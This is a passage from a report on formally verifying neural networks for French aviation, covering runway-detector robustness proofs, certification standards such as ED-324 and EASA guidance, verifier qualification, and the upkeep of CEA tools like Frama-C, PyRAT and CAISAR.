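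On handwritten digits, certified training took 30 passes through the training data to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 11. Each pass also takes longer, because the computer has to calculate the bounds as well as the answer. Handwritten digits are easy, however, and in Durand's experiments on the harder image sets CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the ordinary networks were the most accurate. When he gave the bounds too much weight in the loss, training sometimes failed numerically or produced a network that gave every image the same class. Such a network is perfectly robust, so a robustness figure means little without the accuracy beside it.

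Published comparisons may exaggerate this drawback. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that researchers had often tested these methods with poorly tuned settings, and that almost all the methods did better than their published results when carefully tuned.

### Proving that a detector still finds the runway

In aviation, the main French work on vision concerns landing systems that calculate the aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. ANITI describes three stages. One network draws a box around the runway, another finds the runway's main features, such as its corners, inside the cropped image, and the last stage calculates the position from those features, which conventional geometry can do.

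Public images for this task were scarce, so Airbus, ONERA, IRT Saint Exupéry and the engineering company Scalian made their own. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of mostly synthetic approach images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. The dataset was released with the program that generates the synthetic images and automatically marks the runway's corners. According to ANITI, the test images show 79 runways in synthetic images and 38 in real footage.

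Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, found two main faults with the first version. Some of its approach positions were unrealistic, and it covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new version has about 110,000 images of 260 airports, from five map services and flight simulators. It defines the ODD by the aircraft's position and attitude:

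- between 6,000 and 280 metres before the runway threshold
- within 3 degrees of the centreline on either side
- on a descent path of between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees
- banked by at most 30 degrees far from the runway, and at most 10 degrees over the last 2,500 metres.

The weather is always good, partly because some of the image sources cannot show anything else.

This is as precise as the ODD of ACAS Xu, but it describes where the aircraft is, while the network receives pixels. Damour's team could cover the ODD of ACAS Xu with cells and analyse each one. For the runway detector, Bougacha and colleagues take ten random positions in each of three segments of the approach to each runway. A proof of local robustness covers only a tiny neighbourhood of each resulting image, so the positions in between remain unverified.

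Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, a paper from Airbus and ONERA, set out to prove that small changes to an image do not spoil the box around the runway. They measure the quality of a box by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the predicted box with the true one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of predicted box} + \text{area of true box} - \text{area of overlap}}$$

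IoU is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. In the paper's example, boxes with areas of 6 and 9 overlap in an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/14. The property holds if the IoU stays at or above a threshold, here 0.5, for every allowed change to the image. Unlike ordinary local robustness, this property compares the predicted box with the true one, so a detector that is consistently wrong fails.

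Cohen and colleagues first use an existing verifier to calculate an interval for each of the four edges of the predicted box, then find the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals can have.

Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 in both directions, so its area is 100. The verifier finds that the left and bottom edges of the predicted box lie between 9 and 11, and the right and top edges between 19 and 21. The simple approach is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in the formula. The overlap is at least 64 and the predicted area at most 144, which gives a lower bound of

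$$\frac{64}{100 + 144 - 64} \approx 0.36$$

and the proof fails. But the predicted box would have to be as small as possible in the numerator and as large as possible in the denominator. This is the same fault that makes boxes lose precision on $x - x$.

Cohen and colleagues avoid it by observing that moving one edge away from its true position never raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its interval, so only 16 boxes need checking. In the example, the worst box runs from 11 to 19 and has an IoU of $64/100 = 0.64$, so the proof succeeds.

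This bound is exact for the four intervals but not for the network, because the intervals leave out how the edges move together. If the noise could only shift the whole box by up to 1 in each direction, the true minimum would be $81/119$, or about 0.68.

The test used 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport, between 0.6 and 2 kilometres from the runway. Each image had 256 by 256 pixels, a sixteenth as many as the images in LARD 2.0. The network had three convolutional layers and three ordinary ones. The table gives the share of boxes proved stable with CROWN, the most precise of the three analyses tried for the first step.

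| Change to the image | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact bound adds almost nothing to the computing time, because the first step takes nearly all of it. The proofs hold for larger changes in brightness and contrast than for noise, presumably because a single number describes a brightness or contrast change across the whole image, while noise can change every pixel separately.

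The changes in the table are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The largest noise is then a fifth of a level, too small for an 8-bit camera to record, and the largest change in brightness is two levels.

CROWN, like α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the output, and it needs an interval for the input of every ReLU before it can start. The full version computes these intervals by running CROWN on the part of the network before each ReLU, while a quicker variant uses a simple box analysis. With the exact IoU bound and noise of 0.0004, the full version proved 97.2% of the bounding boxes and the quicker variant proved 8.3%. Box analysis alone proved none.

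Cohen and colleagues used the open-source library Auto-LiRPA for this step, but their method also works with Airbus's DecoMon. Ducoffe (2025) explains in *Introducing DECOMON* that DecoMon replaces each layer of a network built with Keras, a common Python toolkit, with one that computes bounds. The library includes boxes, several forms of CROWN and certified training, and its tutorials cover robustness to sensor noise as well as misclassification. ANITI says that Airbus wanted to make formal methods easier for its data scientists to use, and that its business units use the library.

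Ducoffe also describes a probabilistic option for users who know how the noise is distributed. It can certify perturbations about 1.8 to 3.5 times as large, with at least 99.99% confidence. The guarantee is then probabilistic, so a rare combination of pixel values may still break the property.

### What such a proof is worth on an approach

A pilot on final approach wants to know whether the displayed position is right. The verification proves only that the detector's box would still overlap the runway by a certain amount if an archive image of Reykjavík were slightly altered. The camera will never deliver exactly that image. The ACAS Xu design can check whether the current situation lies in a proved cell, but there is no comparable list of proved cases for camera frames.

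For a network with certified training, the verifier could conceivably run in flight on each frame as it arrives, because a box analysis is quick. But it could only show that the network's answer is stable, since nobody on board knows the true position of the runway in the image.

Another option is a monitor that rejects doubtful frames. ANITI's researchers argue that a monitor should look for images the network is likely to get wrong, rather than images that merely differ from the training data. Their tests on cars and drones showed that monitors built to spot unusual images may not be the best for safety.

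The proof also leaves out much of what the landing system does. The network that Cohen and colleagues verified outputs only four coordinates, so it draws a box even if there is no runway. Larger detectors propose many boxes and then discard the overlapping ones, and the method does not yet cover that step. The threshold of 0.5 is also loose. In the example above, the box from 11 to 19 passes with an IoU of 0.64, although it cuts off all four corners of the true box. If the system cropped the image to that box without a margin, the crop could remove the runway corners that the next stage needs.

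Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate for the first two stages together, using results from Kouvaros and colleagues (2023) on a network that finds key points on the runway. For white noise, the runway detector was stable on every test image up to 0.0002, but the key-point network only up to 0.00000001. They took the smaller number as the limit for both stages. This limit is optimistic, because a change in the first stage's box moves the crop, so the next network receives an image that is shifted as well as noisy.

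The failed proofs may be the most useful part for a certifier. On one approach, with a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to its lowest value, 0.34, when the aircraft was far from the runway. This is partly because the runway looks smaller from far away, and the same error in pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more. If every edge moves inwards by one pixel, the IoU is 0.58 for a box of 8 by 9 pixels and 0.85 for one of 26 by 27.

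Cohen and colleagues treat the result as a design flaw, to be fixed with a safety net or certified training, but 0.34 is a lower bound from an incomplete method, so it does not prove that any change of that size would produce such a bad box. They call stability a minimal requirement, and leave open how far from the runway a detector should be stable and what threshold to use. An engineer would have to settle both before a percentage of proved images could show that a detector meets a requirement.

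### Simulators and tests where proof stops

Changes that matter in practice are hard to express as a small range around each pixel. CEA-List says PyRAT can verify that a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. This is plausible for low light, because a single number can describe a uniform drop in brightness, though the runway proofs weaken after a change of two levels. Rain has no comparable formula, and neither the Confiance.ai result nor the runway experiment covers it.

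The carmaker Stellantis worked with IRT SystemX on driving models. The interview in IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle* reports significant progress on practical methods but says that "formal verification is still an open question".

Attackers can also place a patch next to an object, which changes a few pixels by much more than a small range allows. To defend against such patches, CEA-List has combined PyRAT with PARTICUL, a tool that learns to detect recurring parts of objects in a dataset.

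CAMUS, which Julien Girard-Satabin and three co-authors published in 2020, tackles the missing specification itself. It is a framework for building formal specifications of perception systems with simulators. A simulator knows what is in each scene, because it works from a list of parameters. If $g$ turns the parameters $s$ into an image, and $S$ contains every parameter list that puts a pedestrian in front of the car, the requirement becomes

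$$\forall s \in S: \quad N(g(s)) = \text{pedestrian}$$

The condition now applies to positions and sizes instead of pixels, so an engineer can write it down. The runway generator already uses a similar description, since each LARD 2.0 scenario lists the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway and the time.

A verifier has to bound $g$ as well as the network, but no neural network verifier accepts a photorealistic flight simulator, which is a huge program. A small network that generates images can replace the simulator, as in the competition's image-generation benchmark, which PyRAT solved completely.

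A proof of this kind would cover only the images that $g$ can produce. Bougacha and colleagues found that their five image sources placed the same runway in slightly different positions. The difference was usually a few metres, but the labels were unusable until the team calibrated each source separately. A proof based on one simulator might therefore not hold for another, let alone for a real camera.

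AIMOS, CEA's testing tool, tests a network instead of proving properties of it, and needs neither a simulator nor access to the network's internals. It uses metamorphic testing, a method with a long history in ordinary software, which Chihani (2023) explains in *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*. The engineer states how a change to the input should affect the output, and AIMOS generates test cases and checks whether the relation holds. For example, darkening or blurring a photograph should not change its class, and mirroring a runway image should mirror the bounding box.

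Nobody has to label the new images, because the test compares the network's outputs on the original and changed images. The changes can be as large as those that occur in service, such as a realistic blur. A verifier would need far too wide a range around each pixel to cover them. But a network that misses the runway in both the original and the mirrored image can pass the test. Chihani considered the tool mature by 2023 and saw little research left to do on it. CEA was in contact with Siemens in Germany about using such relations to guide networks that generate new test images.

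## What will aviation certification require of neural networks, and what can proof contribute?

A proof helps get a neural network onto an aircraft only if an aviation authority accepts it as evidence. Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has finished its rules for neural networks. The drafts make fairly clear what engineers will have to show, but not how they should show it.

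### How airborne software gets approved today

Both authorities accept the same standard for conventional airborne software. RTCA publishes it as DO-178C, and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, publishes it as ED-12C. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers assess what would happen if the function failed, and give it a development assurance level from A (the strictest) to E.
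2. They write high-level requirements for the software and refine them into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from.
3. They write the code and record which requirement each part of it implements.
4. They check each step against the one before with reviews, analyses and tests.

Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, most of them from ONERA, summarise the levels in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*:

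| Level | Effect of a failure | How far engineers trace requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on or land safely | to the executable program |
| B | hazardous: serious injuries, perhaps deaths | to the source code |
| C | major: much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | to the source code |
| D | minor: some inconvenience | tests are enough |
| E | none | no particular requirement |

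From level C upwards, engineers also measure how much of the code their tests execute. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests written from the requirements never reach a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

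Two companion documents matter for proofs. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods (techniques based on mathematical proof), lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with proofs if the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method is sound, and the engineers justify every assumption. Since a proof doesn't run the code, they can't measure test coverage. Instead they show that each proof covers all the inputs mentioned in its requirement, that the requirements together are complete, and that the code has no unintended functions. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer remain compulsory. DO-330 specifies when engineers must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for them to use its output without checking it.

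### The precedent: Caveat at Airbus

Airbus has already obtained certification credit for proofs. Its engineers used Caveat, a CEA tool for C programs and a forerunner of CEA's Frama-C, on some of the A380's level A software, the most critical category. Airbus engineers and Virginie Wiels of ONERA described the practice at a formal methods conference in 2009.

Programmers normally test each C function separately against its low-level requirements. With Caveat, they wrote those requirements as logical conditions on the function's start and end. For example, a function that limits a steering command to 25 degrees either way might have the end condition "the result lies between -25 and 25, and equals the command if the command was already in that range". Caveat worked backwards through the code to find what had to be true at the start for the end condition to hold, then tried to prove that it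 was. A successful proof covered every possible command and replaced the unit tests for that function. The A380 came under the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, which mentioned formal methods only as an alternative way to comply.

So authorities will accept a proof in place of a test. But each of those C functions was small and had its own written requirement. Nobody can say what an individual unit in an ACAS Xu network is for, so an engineer has to prove properties of the whole network at once.

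### Where a trained network breaks the scheme

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, list the mismatches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers can still write requirements for the network as a whole, such as the advisory it should give in a certain situation. But they cannot trace the value of any of an ACAS Xu network's 13,305 parameters to a low-level requirement, because the training data take the place of the detailed design.

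Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. A network's program consists of loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU function, so a single test executes every line. If some ReLUs receive negative values and others positive ones, that test also takes both branches. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore give 100% coverage. For ACAS Xu, that test would try only one of up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

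Their other concerns are behaviour outside the training data and small differences between the computers that train a network and those that run it on board. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, conclude in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the existing standards are insufficient and that no certification process for AI-based systems is available yet.

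### What ED-324/ARP6983 will ask for

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has worked on this gap since 2019. Its ED-324/ARP6983 leaves DO-178C in place and adds a layer above it for the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs, which engineers treat as a single item. For ACAS Xu, the constituent would presumably include the conversion from feet to the network's own units, so the conversion constants would get the same scrutiny as the weights.

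Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft process, which engineers would follow roughly in this order:

1. **Safety assessment.** They work out the effect of a failure, as for any other system, and derive the assurance level.
2. **Requirements and architecture.** They define what the constituent must do and how its parts fit together.
3. **Data.** They set quality criteria, collect and prepare the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
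4. **Model design.** They build, train and optimise the model.
5. **Validation and verification.** They check that the requirements are right, and then that the data, the processing and the trained model meet them.
6. **Implementation.** They show that the model keeps its performance on the aircraft's architecture. The usual software and hardware standards then apply.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. They draw the new process as a W, with one V for the trained model and a second for its implementation. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the W-shaped process in two joint projects. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report on the second project, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the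 model moves from the development computer to the aircraft.

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and models that no longer change once in service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft. It excludes information security and human factors. Engineers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment gives a level stricter than C.

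That last limit may exclude collision avoidance, the field's favourite example. A wrong advisory from a collision-avoidance system can contribute to a mid-air collision, which suggests level A or B unless other safeguards reduce the effect. The safety net in the Airbus design would not be enough on its own to justify a lower level. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a network's level simply because it is part of a larger system.

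The standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot at SAE and aimed to publish in June 2026. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Use cases and other supporting material should follow by mid-2027. A second edition is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

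### What EASA and the FAA are doing meanwhile

EASA has gone furthest in writing down objectives. The second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work in a team with people, and level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. These levels describe autonomy and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

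The central idea is "learning assurance", which means that engineers must give adequate grounds to believe they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as required, generalises to new inputs and is robust. At first, EASA will accept only offline supervised learning and will not accept any machine learning in components at level A or B.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are following slowly. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply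 the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving towards these domain-specific requirements.

EASA (2026) published the third issue of the concept paper as a proposal on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds coverage of level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA calls it the last concept paper under its current roadmap. EASA had worried that ED-324 would come too late to support its rulemaking, and the new date can only have increased that concern.

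Until the rules exist, EASA handles applications individually, through special conditions based on the concept paper. The FAA has made the case-by-case approach its strategy. Its first example is a Collins Aerospace function that uses a small neural network, in place of a slower algorithm, to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, so that a bad recommendation would do little harm. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance that did not relax the usual assurance requirements for the network.

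The FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants applicants to state and meet requirements on six characteristics of the trained model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Proof fits this preference well because a verifier examines only the finished network. It can bound sensitivity over a whole region of inputs, for example, whereas tests only sample that region. A verifier such as PyRAT doesn't measure expected error or confidence, which are statistical.

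### The French hand in the drafts

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper published in 2021 by the DEEL working group in Toulouse, was an early attempt to set out what a certifiable network would need. In Perotto and colleagues' summary, the desirable properties are auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, verifiability and clear specification. The white paper's first author, Hervé Delseny of Airbus, was one of the engineers who described the Caveat proofs in 2009. The ED-324 committee drew on the white paper, and Cima and colleagues considered its findings compatible with their own.

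Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales co-chair the European half of the committee for the standard. Gabreau and colleagues state that some of the engineers who wrote the ACAS Xu assurance case were also active members. ANITI's certification group contributed to the same ACAS Xu work, which provided a worked example of the committee's ideas.

A largely French team also carried out EASA's own two-year research project, MLEAP. The team consisted of Airbus Protect, the national metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells verification tools. EASA says the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance with learning assurance. Its three use cases were ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control and the inspection of aircraft from images.

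Much of the evidence on how to apply the future rules therefore comes from a small group that is also helping to write them. This makes the rules more practical, but a certification authority's acceptance of the ACAS Xu argument would be a much stronger test than agreement within the group.

ONERA's analysis of Aidge deals with a more mundane problem, the paperwork. Perotto and colleagues object that the common training platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch, hand the network over to proprietary or opaque modules when it moves to the target hardware. An applicant could then not explain how the code on board relates to the trained model. Aidge, which about twenty French organisations are developing in the DeepGreen project, is open source from training to code generation. The analysis sets four requirements for it:

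- **Determinism:** the user controls every random choice, so repeating an operation gives exactly the same result.
- **Traceability:** each layer keeps the same label from the model to the source code.
- **Reproducibility:** a record of every step and parameter lets someone else repeat the whole development.
- **Formalisation:** every model and operation has an unambiguous mathematical description.

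Aidge would store the data, the design domain and the hardware description in one project and generate part of the certification file from it. In 2024 this was a plan based on a preliminary analysis, and no file had been finished. The fourth requirement would also help verifiers by removing doubt about which function they are analysing.

### Objective by objective

Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or processes for meeting them, so an applicant has to argue that a proof is suitable evidence. The table below shows what a verifier can contribute to each main objective. In EASA's codes, DM stands for data management and LM for learning management.

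| What engineers must show | What a verifier can supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A defined design domain | nothing, since it needs the domain as an input | the whole task |
| Complete and correctly labelled data (DM-07, DM-08) | very little | checks of the data themselves |
| A known training environment (LM-03) | a proof about the finished network that does not rely on the training tools | documentation |
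| Good performance on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | nothing | tests and metrics |
| Limits on errors with new inputs (LM-04) | full coverage if a complete specification exists | statistics in all other cases |
| Stability and robustness | proofs for every small change around an input or within a cell | larger and more realistic changes |
| Intended behaviour | proofs of any property that engineers can state formally | everything they cannot state |
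| No harm from changing the model for use on board (LM-06) | direct verification of the changed network | the compiled program |
| Running time and memory | nothing | analysis of the code |
| Explanations, human oversight and monitoring in service | nothing | design, training and trials |

Proof works best for checking robustness and intended behaviour. EASA and Collins Aerospace reached the same view in their ForMuLA project, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). They studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. They used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The Collins RUL benchmark in VNN-COMP is a version of the same problem, and PyRAT solved it completely in 2025.

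The objective on new inputs, LM-04, shows what a proof can add to testing. Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of real situations. The chance that it passes $n$ independent, representative tests is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show a rate below one in 100,000 takes some 300,000 tests. The earlier campaign of 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu could at best have shown a rate below two in a million, and only if the encounters were a fair sample of real ones. A proof over a cell needs no sample, because it covers every point in the cell.

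The share of cells proved is not a failure rate, because it is calculated without regard to how much time aircraft spend in each cell. The best networks for ACAS Xu pass in about 93% of cells with varying speeds, and the failures are concentrated where the system orders a turn. Aircraft spend little time in those cells, but mistakes there matter most.

For LM-06, the objective on changed networks, the Airbus team used PyRAT to verify the 8-bit version directly. The alternative is to prove that the original and changed networks always give nearly the same output, but every verifier timed out on this kind of property in the CAISAR experiments.

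### Does the verifier itself need qualifying?

A verifier will almost certainly need to be qualified if an engineer wants certification credit for its proofs. DO-330 has five levels of tool qualification, and the level required depends on the damage a faulty tool could do. A code generator such as ACETONE can put an error into the aircraft's software, so it faces the strictest demands unless engineers check its output by other means. A verifier faces less strict demands because it can only overlook an existing error.

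This normally places a verifier at the lowest level, where engineers specify what they need the tool to do and test that it does it. If they use its proofs to drop some other kind of check on level A or B software, the verifier moves up one level, and they also need evidence of how the developers built it. A customer working alone could probably qualify PyRAT, which is closed source, at the lowest level, but would need development records from CEA List for the next level.

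Testing a verifier is hard because the dangerous case is a false property that looks true. The competition benchmarks SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, whose answers are known in advance, are the sort of test an engineer would want. A qualification file would also have to explain PyRAT's disputed proofs on MetaRoom.

DO-333 requires soundness, which PyRAT can provide only when it runs on a CPU. It also requires a precise notation, but Cordeiro and colleagues complained in 2025 that neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX had a formal definition. The assumption that the network analysed matches the program on board must be justified too.

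Independent checking would avoid part of this work. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. The passage concerns AI-based tools, which PyRAT is not, but the reasoning is the same as in DO-330. Counterexamples can already be verified this way, and so could the checkable proofs that the competition's organisers hope for. Engineers would then have to qualify only the small program that checks the proofs.

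### Promising, and for how much?

Both the regulator and industry have supported the optimistic view. EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can serve a set of key objectives, and the MLEAP project page describes them as an efficient means of doing so. Engineers from Airbus and ONERA went further and built a whole argument for ACAS Xu around proofs. According to the abstract on Caterina Urban's website for the tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, industry already uses formal methods to certify critical applications. The tutorial's example is a network that replaces a calculation of braking distance. "Hypersafety" properties compare several runs of a network, and one for braking might be that better brakes never increase the estimated distance.

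The main reservation comes from EASA itself, which lists the scalability and applicability of the tools as the open challenge of ForMuLA, above all for models with many inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues place formal analysis of networks among the emerging methods that EASA is still exploring as a means of compliance. The ED-324 committee's slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted error rates, a definition that suits tests and statistics more naturally than proofs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American government report, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems at all.

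These positions are mostly about different networks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The networks for collision avoidance, bearing life and braking distance have few inputs, or few that vary. Engineers can also check the collision avoidance network against a reference table and the braking distance network against a calculation. For networks like these, a proof can cover several rows of the table above. For a network that processes camera images, a proof covers only part of the robustness row, for changes too small to matter much in flight, and engineers have to fill the other rows by other means.

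The case for proof is also weaker for now, because neither the first issue of ED-324 nor EASA's initial policy goes above level C. Proof is most valuable at levels A and B, where testing is most demanding and where Airbus earned its credit with Caveat. An applicant at level C or D may well find testing cheaper than qualifying a verifier. EASA intends to revisit its limit as assurance techniques improve, and the ACAS Xu work is probably the most developed French argument that these techniques have improved for at least one kind of function.

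## Who pays for these tools and keeps them working?

An airliner can stay in service for decades. A manufacturer that uses a verifier's proofs as certification evidence will have to run the verifier again whenever it retrains the network or replaces the onboard computer, perhaps long after the original developers have moved on. The usual argument for institutes is that they employ permanent engineers with a public mission, while a university tool may depend on a doctoral student who leaves after a few years. Alberti and colleagues make a version of this argument for CAISAR, which they say has the "durable support" of CEA List and a dedicated team. They doubt the long-term prospects of SAVer, a verifier for support vector machines whose development seems to have stopped.

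### A state institute with industrial customers

CEA is a state body with about 20,000 staff, and part of its job is to work on companies' problems. CeCILL-C, a free-software licence that CEA wrote with other French research bodies and that Lourdeaux (2023) attached to a dataset, describes CEA as a public establishment for scientific, technical and industrial research. The licence does not use the word "industrial" in its description of CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, which helped write it.

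CEA's internship advertisement *M1/M2 Internship in Computer Science / Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2025) lists the organisation's fields as the energy transition, the digital transition, medical technology, and defence and security, all supported by basic research. This list does not oblige anyone to maintain a particular program. Judging whether CEA does so in practice requires looking at a tool old enough that it would have stopped working without maintenance.

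### Caveat wore out, and CEA replaced it

Caveat is the prover for C programs that earned Airbus its certification credit. CEA seems to have begun work on it in the early 1990s, since Thomasnet's 2004 press release, *Caveat, a New Tool to Ensure Reliability of Critical Software*, cites more than ten years of research. CEA, Airbus France and the electricity company EDF paid for the work, and the two companies tested the tool during its development. Airbus later used it on the A380, and a few years after that on the A350 and the A400M.

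In *From 80% to 99%* (2017), Loïc Correnson of CEA List told other users of CEA's software that Caveat was becoming obsolete by 2010. The obvious replacement was Frama-C, CEA's newer platform for analysing C programs, whose WP plug-in proves properties of C functions much as Caveat did. But Airbus already had a large stock of specifications written for Caveat, and Caveat proved 96% of the conditions automatically. The new tool had to accept the old specifications and prove more than 96% of the conditions automatically.

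WP did much worse at first. In 2011, CEA tried it on four functions. For three of them, WP generated 102 conditions. WP and the automatic prover Alt-Ergo settled 51, engineers proved 47 by hand in Coq, a proof assistant, and 4 stayed open. On the fourth, WP ran out of time before generating the conditions.

Correnson's team found that automatic provers are sensitive to irrelevant hypotheses. A prover that can show "A implies B" may fail on "A and C imply B", which follows from it, because it spends time on C. The team wrote a library, Qed, that simplifies each formula before a prover receives it. In 2012 the same four functions produced 230 conditions, and automatic provers proved all but one.

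In 2014 three CEA researcher-engineers went through Airbus's test modules one at a time, fixing whatever kept each below 100% automatic proofs. In one module, the share of automatic proofs rose from 35% in 2012 to 95% in 2014 and 100% in 2016. Airbus and CEA also set up regression tests and training courses. In 2017 Airbus deployed the result to its operational teams, with a support contract under which Airbus reports problems, CEA proposes fixes, and Airbus validates them.

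CEA still had to do research on the same program that Airbus needed to stay stable, so it keeps two versions of the code. Researchers work on the main version, which the public releases come from. Improvements reach Airbus's version only after they pass its benchmarks, and fixes made for Airbus are later added to the main version.

Frama-C has had regular releases since its first public one in 2008. Its versions are named after chemical elements. Correnson's 2017 talk mentions Phosphorus, element 15, and Frama-C's download page now offers an installer for 33.0 Arsenic, so CEA has published about two versions a year since then. OCaml's *package frama-c* (2026) dates the newest package to 26 July 2026.

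This is good evidence that CEA can look after a tool for a customer, but weaker evidence that it does so because of its mission. CEA let Caveat go but saved the customer's specifications and proofs, working over seven years with a demanding customer. Frama-C has many more users to please, including, according to CEA-List, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, EDF, Thales and Dassault Aviation.

### The record so far for PyRAT and CAISAR

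PyRAT and CAISAR come partly from the same people. OCaml's *package frama-c* lists among its authors Michele Alberti, François Bobot and Zakaria Chihani, who also wrote the CAISAR papers, and Tristan Le Gall, who wrote the PyRAT paper with two others. Bobot was one of the three engineers on the 2014 Airbus task force.

CEA-List presents PyRAT as the principle behind Frama-C adapted to Python. This description is loose, since PyRAT analyses the network and not the Python program around it, but both PyRAT and Frama-C's Eva plug-in use abstract interpretation. According to CEA's web page for PyRAT, a more practical motive was that the team had trouble connecting existing tools to its networks.

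CAISAR has a public changelog, so anyone can check how well it is maintained. OCaml's archive dates the first release to 13 July 2022. Version 0.2 followed eleven months later, and version 1.0 came out in December 2023. Since then a major version has appeared roughly every six months, in June 2024, January 2025, June 2025 and December 2025, followed by version 6.0.

Many entries in CAISAR's changelog concern software maintained by others. CAISAR calls external verifiers, whose options and input formats change from time to time. Its developers have added support for Marabou 2.0, updated the settings for α,β-CROWN and AIMOS "to match upstream", and moved to newer versions of Why3. This work rarely leads to a paper, but without it an engineer who reinstalled CAISAR after two years might find that some of the verifiers no longer start.

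The dated public record for PyRAT consists mostly of papers and competition entries. Development began in 2019, and the team has entered VNN-COMP every year from 2023 to 2026. This shows that people are working on the program, but not whether the current version can still reproduce results from the 2023 version, as a certification file would require.

### Who does the work

Lemesle and colleagues list five main contributors to PyRAT. Two are marked as past, Serge Durand and Samuel Akinwande, leaving Augustin Lemesle, Julien Lehmann and Le Gall. Durand was a doctoral student when he worked out ReCIPH, PyRAT's rule for choosing which input to cut. One of PyRAT's strongest features therefore came from a temporary contributor, the kind university tools depend on.

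If there is a difference, it is that the rule stayed in PyRAT after Durand left, and the remaining developers describe it and plan to extend the splitting methods to new layers. Alberti and colleagues also thank him for his help with Marabou and PyRAT.

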